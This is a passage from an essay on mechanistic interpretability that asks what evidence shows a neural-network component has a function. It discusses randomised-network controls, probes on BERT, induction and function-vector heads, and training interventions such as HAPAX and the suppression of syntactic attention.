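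Larger lesions might also have worked better. Jonas and Kording concede that removing the console's whole graphics chip could separate graphics from other functions, but they don't count this as understanding because it shows where something happens, not how. That standard seems too demanding for lesion methods, which can establish that a part matters without explaining how it works. The experiment is more persuasive as a warning against concluding that a transistor is for a game just because the game fails without it.

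### Networks with nothing to find

Researchers can also test a method on a system that has no relevant mechanism. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

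A network with random weights is the equivalent of the salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects reports of methods that produced plausible explanations of such networks, among them sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits. Correcting for multiple comparisons is often not enough, because a random network can give results that are well above chance. The paper therefore proposes applying the same method to many randomised copies of the network. If $B$ is the number of copies and $k$ is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

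$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is about 0.01.

The researchers tried this with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activity. They gave film reviews to BERT, an early language model, and trained a probe on each layer to predict whether a review was positive. Every probe did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 randomised copies of BERT. Probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did significantly better than those on the randomised copies only in the middle layers.

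Random layers do well because they pass on much of the information already in the words. A review that contains "dreadful" can be recognised as negative even after random weights have scrambled its encoding. In a third experiment, the researchers kept the trained word encodings in a small Pythia model and randomised only the later layers. Probes could estimate the location of a named place from the word encodings alone, explaining about 45% of the variation. This fell to about 38% after the random layers. Probes did significantly better on the final layers of the trained model, so the trained layers had added or preserved information that the random ones had not.

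This control is less useful for lesions. A random network hasn't learned any grammar, so removing its units can't reduce its accuracy below guessing, and a fall in the trained network's accuracy will look impressive by comparison. The two-pathway network is a better test for a lesion method because it can do its task and we know how it does it. It shows that removing one part at a time can miss every part that matters. Exhaustive studies of other very small networks have found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even when researchers kept only the smallest circuits that worked.

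If a response or structure appears in the trained network but not in randomised copies, training probably produced it, though it could still be a vestige or by-product.

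## What evidence shows that a component has a function

Someone who says that a unit is *for* detecting plural subjects could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Theory of function it satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| The unit carries information about number | Its activity distinguishes plural from singular subjects in new sentences, and does so better than in randomised copies of the network | None |
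| The network uses that information | Giving the unit its activity from a matching singular sentence changes the verb | None yet, since the causal-role theory also needs an account of what the unit contributes |
| The unit plays a stated role in a larger mechanism | The parts before and after the unit behave as this role predicts and as rival roles do not | Causal role |
| The unit is there because it plays that role | Whether the unit forms or lasts depends on whether the role lowers the loss during training | Selected effects, and modern history if the role still maintained the unit late in training |

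Each claim is harder to establish than the one before it, but a part can satisfy a version of the last claim without satisfying the others. A vestige, for example, may exist because of a role it no longer plays.

### Two standards for explaining a mechanism

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by coordinating several methods. Decomposition divides a capacity into simpler ones, localization assigns each of these to a part, and recomposition puts the parts back together. They think single methods explain too little. For instance, the image model CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Highlighting the label as the influential part of the picture doesn't explain the mistake, which made more sense once researchers found units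 in CLIP that respond to both images and text.

Chris Olah and his colleagues studied a group of curve detectors in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. They generated the images that most strongly activated each unit, and some units seemed to respond to curves. Natural photographs supported this, but the units might have been recognising particular curved objects. So the researchers made artificial curves, and the units responded to them regardless of their colour or whether they were filled in. The researchers then traced the connections back towards the input and found that edge filters fed units for lines and early curves, which in turn fed the curve detectors. Finally, they set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand to match this description, and it responded to test images much as the original did.

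The hand-built circuit is good evidence for the description, because leaving out an important step would probably have changed the responses. But the circuit covers only how the units come to respond to curves, not how later layers use those responses. Showing that the units have a role in recognising cars, for example, would also require tracing their connections to later layers.

Critics object that biologists' methods have not yet explained the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers know every weight in a network and can run any experiment on it. This should make the methods more likely to succeed, although Jonas and Kording had the same access to their chip and standard methods still gave misleading results.

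Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more concerned with what a given result entitles a researcher to conclude. They start from the warning that every finding depends partly on how researchers measured it, and then offer five principles:

- Treat the choice of what to explain (a unit, a circuit or a whole population) as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
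- Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
- Distinguish the roles of single parts from the way the parts depend on one another.
- Look for what stays the same across training runs and other conditions, then reconsider the choice of what to explain.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the third principle with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts a finch's singing, but birds with permanent damage to that region soon recover the ability to sing. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so the immediate effect doesn't show what the silenced region itself contributes.

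While a mouse prepares a movement, a motor area is active in both halves of its brain. When researchers briefly silenced this area in one half, its activity there quickly returned to the usual pattern. When they silenced it in both halves, the usual pattern did not return. Each half can apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers would miss if they studied only one half.

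None of these principles concerns why a part exists. Researchers who met both standards would have shown that a part has a causal-role function, but the part could still have arisen by accident.

### Whether the component is the right thing to explain

Some of the evidence that Hu and colleagues collect could support the more sceptical view that components are the wrong things to explain. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers can still read out details of a task from the population after excluding the neurons that are individually selective for them. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same network may recover different individual features but the same larger space containing them. Language models can keep much the same algorithm through training while the components that carry it out change. A sceptic could conclude that functions belong to populations or algorithms, and that a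 claim about one attention head's function describes only what that head happens to do at one point in training.

Hu and colleagues don't go that far, because researchers have also found single units that have a recognisable meaning and affect a network's behaviour. A causal-role theorist can also accept some turnover, because when a role passes from one component to another, it becomes the second component's function. The sceptic has a better case against historical claims about function. If a role moves between heads, as the plural signal did in Pythia-1b, training may explain why *some* head has the role without explaining why this particular head does.

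### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, are a useful test because researchers know a lot about both how they work and how they form. Take the text "Mrs Dursley smiled. Mrs", and treat each word as one token. Two heads in different layers make "Dursley" a likely next word:

1. At "Dursley", a previous-token head records that the token before it was "Mrs".
2. At the second "Mrs", the induction head's query matches the key of any token that came straight after "Mrs", so the head attends to "Dursley".
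3. The induction head copies information about "Dursley" to the current position, which raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

To find such heads, researchers feed a model $s$ random tokens twice in a row, so that it can't rely on familiar phrases. If $A_{j,k}$ is the attention a head pays to token $k$ while processing token $j$, its prefix-matching score is

$$\frac{1}{s-1}\sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\;i+1}$$

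This is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, a model's ability to improve its predictions by using earlier parts of the text. The paper measured this ability as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, the difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

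One-layer models can't combine two heads in this way, and they never showed the sudden improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues then changed the architecture so that a head could mix each token's key with the previous token's key, which made a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

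This is strong evidence of a causal role in those small models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the largest models and relied mainly on the timing. They acknowledged that the models might be learning to combine layers in general at that point, which would also make other mechanisms possible.

### Heads that changed jobs

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured in-context learning by testing whether a model could pick up a task from ten examples in its prompt. For instance, given a list of countries and their capitals, the model would have to give the capital of a new country. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output seems to encode the task. To identify function-vector heads, they took each head's average output on correct examples of a task and inserted it into prompts whose example answers had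 been shuffled. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more probable.

Yin and Steinhardt removed attention heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads generally reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads, which reduced it more than removing random heads. But heads' induction and function-vector scores are correlated, so some of the induction heads removed probably served both functions. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the test without removing the 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads.

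On the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, however, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap shrank as the models grew. Whether induction heads have a function in "in-context learning" therefore depends on which capacity a researcher means by that term.

Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function-vector heads began as induction heads, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no function-vector head became an induction head.

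One explanation is that copying is an intermediate stage that ends when a better mechanism becomes available. Another is that these heads combine copying with other jobs, which weakens the attention pattern that the induction score measures. Yin and Steinhardt favour the first explanation, partly because function-vector heads with low induction scores still matter a lot.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the heads with the largest effects attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but some of them don't show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens. A converted head may still attend to much the same tokens as before and have changed only in how it uses the information there.

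If such a head has stopped copying, the theories of function disagree about what it is now for.

| Theory | Function of the converted head at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Selected effects | Continuing patterns, and also conveying the task if training later favoured that |
| Modern history | Conveying the task, if this has recently maintained the head's weights |
| Garson's generalized theory | Whichever of the two effects let the head's weights outlast their rivals |
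| Derived from the training procedure | Helping to lower the loss, or capturing whatever regularity the head has come to fit |
| Causal role | Conveying the task, in an account of learning from examples |
| Designer's purpose | Moving information between tokens |

If the head still copies, continuing patterns may also be one of its causal-role functions. Its historical functions are less certain, because the scores show when the head did each job but not whether either job explains why it formed or lasted.

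### Changing what training rewards

Ablating parts of a trained network can't supply the missing evidence about its history, because networks with different histories can end up with the same weights. Removing a part that no longer has a function can also do damage. For example, if an old part adds 5 to a signal and a later part subtracts 5, the two cancel out, but removing only the old part leaves the signal 5 too low.

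Saphra describes this kind of entanglement in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. She also notes the opposite error, since a part may be unimportant in the finished network even though the network needed it during training. Her main example is the tawny-flanked prinia, an African bird whose egg markings differ between individuals. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage, but there is now much better evidence that they help the bird tell its own eggs from those that cuckoo finches lay in its nest. When a host species spreads to an island without such parasites, its eggs gradually lose their markings. This is good evidence about why the markings exist, because they fade after they stop being useful for spotting parasites' eggs.

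Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, did a similar experiment on induction heads. They trained two language models, each with a billion parameters, from the same starting weights and on the same 42 billion tokens. They trained one model normally. For the other, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the text. An induction head could have predicted these tokens, which made up 31.7% of the total. The researchers called this procedure HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once.

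After 5,000 steps, the ordinary model was 93.7% accurate at continuing repeated random sequences, while the HAPAX model was 13.3% accurate. A third model, which left out the same number of tokens at random, reached 93.5%, so the reduced training signal alone doesn't explain the difference. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80% at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

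This is much better evidence for a historical claim than any ablation, because it shows that strong induction heads mostly fail to form when copying doesn't lower the loss. However, HAPAX training also discouraged copying, because it left out the cases where copying gives the right answer but kept those where it gives the wrong one, such as a first "Mrs Potter" after several mentions of "Mrs Dursley". Consistent with this, six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the HAPAX model made the repeated token *less* likely, compared with two in the ordinary model. An island without parasites is a cleaner test because it removes a reward without adding a penalty, unless plain eggs have some advantage there.

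Şahin and colleagues also gave a randomly initialised model the output of a trained layer that contained previous-token heads. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest induction heads in the fully trained model. A slight tendency to match patterns seems to have been present by chance, like a useful mutation, before training strengthened it.

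One can also change how *often* copying pays. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each training text $z$ contributed to an induction head with

$$\mathcal I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

where $f$ measures how well the head does its job, $H$ describes the curvature of the loss, and the gradients cover only the head's own weights. A text scores highly if giving it slightly more weight in training would strengthen the head. The top texts were full of repetition, such as XML, LaTeX and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg".

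They then retrained small Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters. Leaving out the most influential texts, at most 10% of the total, made the heads emerge later or more weakly, and repeating these texts made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random texts had almost no effect. The researchers chose the influential texts for their predicted effect on the heads, so the repetition within those texts is better evidence of what training favoured than the retraining results are. The heads eventually reached similar scores, so they don't depend on a few special texts. Copying presumably lowers the loss a little on most kinds of text.

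HAPAX also tested whether a model must learn to copy before it can learn from examples. On 34 tasks that require producing an answer rather than copying it, the HAPAX model averaged 19.5% accuracy and the ordinary model 20.6%. When the examples in the prompt never included the right answer, the HAPAX model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed in the HAPAX model and contributed to its performance. These accuracies are low, some weak induction remained, and the main comparison rests on one training run per model, though two extra runs gave similar results. The results still make it unlikely that function-vector heads require a stage of strong copying, although many of them may pass through one in ordinary training.

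### Suppressing a structure during training

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) changed a structure rather than what training rewards. They studied BERT, which learns by predicting hidden words. Some of its attention heads each specialise in a grammatical relation, such as linking verbs to their objects or nouns to their adjectives. Earlier work had shown that pruning these heads from a trained model does more damage than pruning others. But across 25 copies of BERT trained from different starting points, the strength of this syntactic attention did not correlate significantly with performance on a grammar test.

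Following the model through training gave a clearer result. Syntactic attention was the structure that Saphra mentioned in her interview, and it rose abruptly at around step 20,000, just before grammatical ability improved. To find out whether one depended on the other, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

Here $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the greatest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ discourages syntactic attention and a negative one encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. Guessing would score 50% on the grammar test.

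| Syntactic attention | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Encouraging the structure made it and the grammatical ability appear earlier, while suppressing it prevented both sudden improvements. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for developing grammatical abilities. That seems too strong, since the suppressed model still performed well above chance, and they accept that it eventually learned other ways to handle some of the grammar. The penalty also discouraged *any* head from attending to a word's grammatical partners, so the model may have performed worse because it had less access to informative words, whether or not it needed specialised heads.

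The structure may also have drawbacks. Suppressing it for the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss, though the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention competes with another useful strategy, which appears at around step 6,000 when they suppress the structure. When they continued the suppression well beyond that point, syntactic attention never rose suddenly, even after they removed the penalty. Ablating the structure in the finished model would not have revealed this competition or the effect of prolonged suppression.

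Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training also leaves the finished model without it, so the model may have needed it to *learn* grammar or may need it to *use* grammar. Starting the suppression only after the model had learned grammar would help to separate these possibilities. If accuracy stayed high, syntactic attention would have been useful for learning grammar but not for using it afterwards.

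The birds on islands and the suppression of syntactic attention are different kinds of evidence about function, although Saphra presents them as the same kind, since in both cases something changes a cause and we observe the effect. On the islands, the egg markings faded after they stopped benefiting the birds. Chen and colleagues instead removed the structure itself and found that the benefit shrank, which is more like painting over the eggs to see whether the birds still recognise them. This shows that the structure helps, which a selected-effects theorist needs, but not that the structure is there because it helps.

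One could test that by leaving out of the loss the words that are much easier to predict from their grammatical partners, as HAPAX did for copying. If the specialised heads formed anyway, their help in predicting those words would not explain why the heads exist. This experiment would be harder to design than the one on copying, because most words depend on their grammatical partners to some extent, whereas a program can easily find a repeated pair of tokens.
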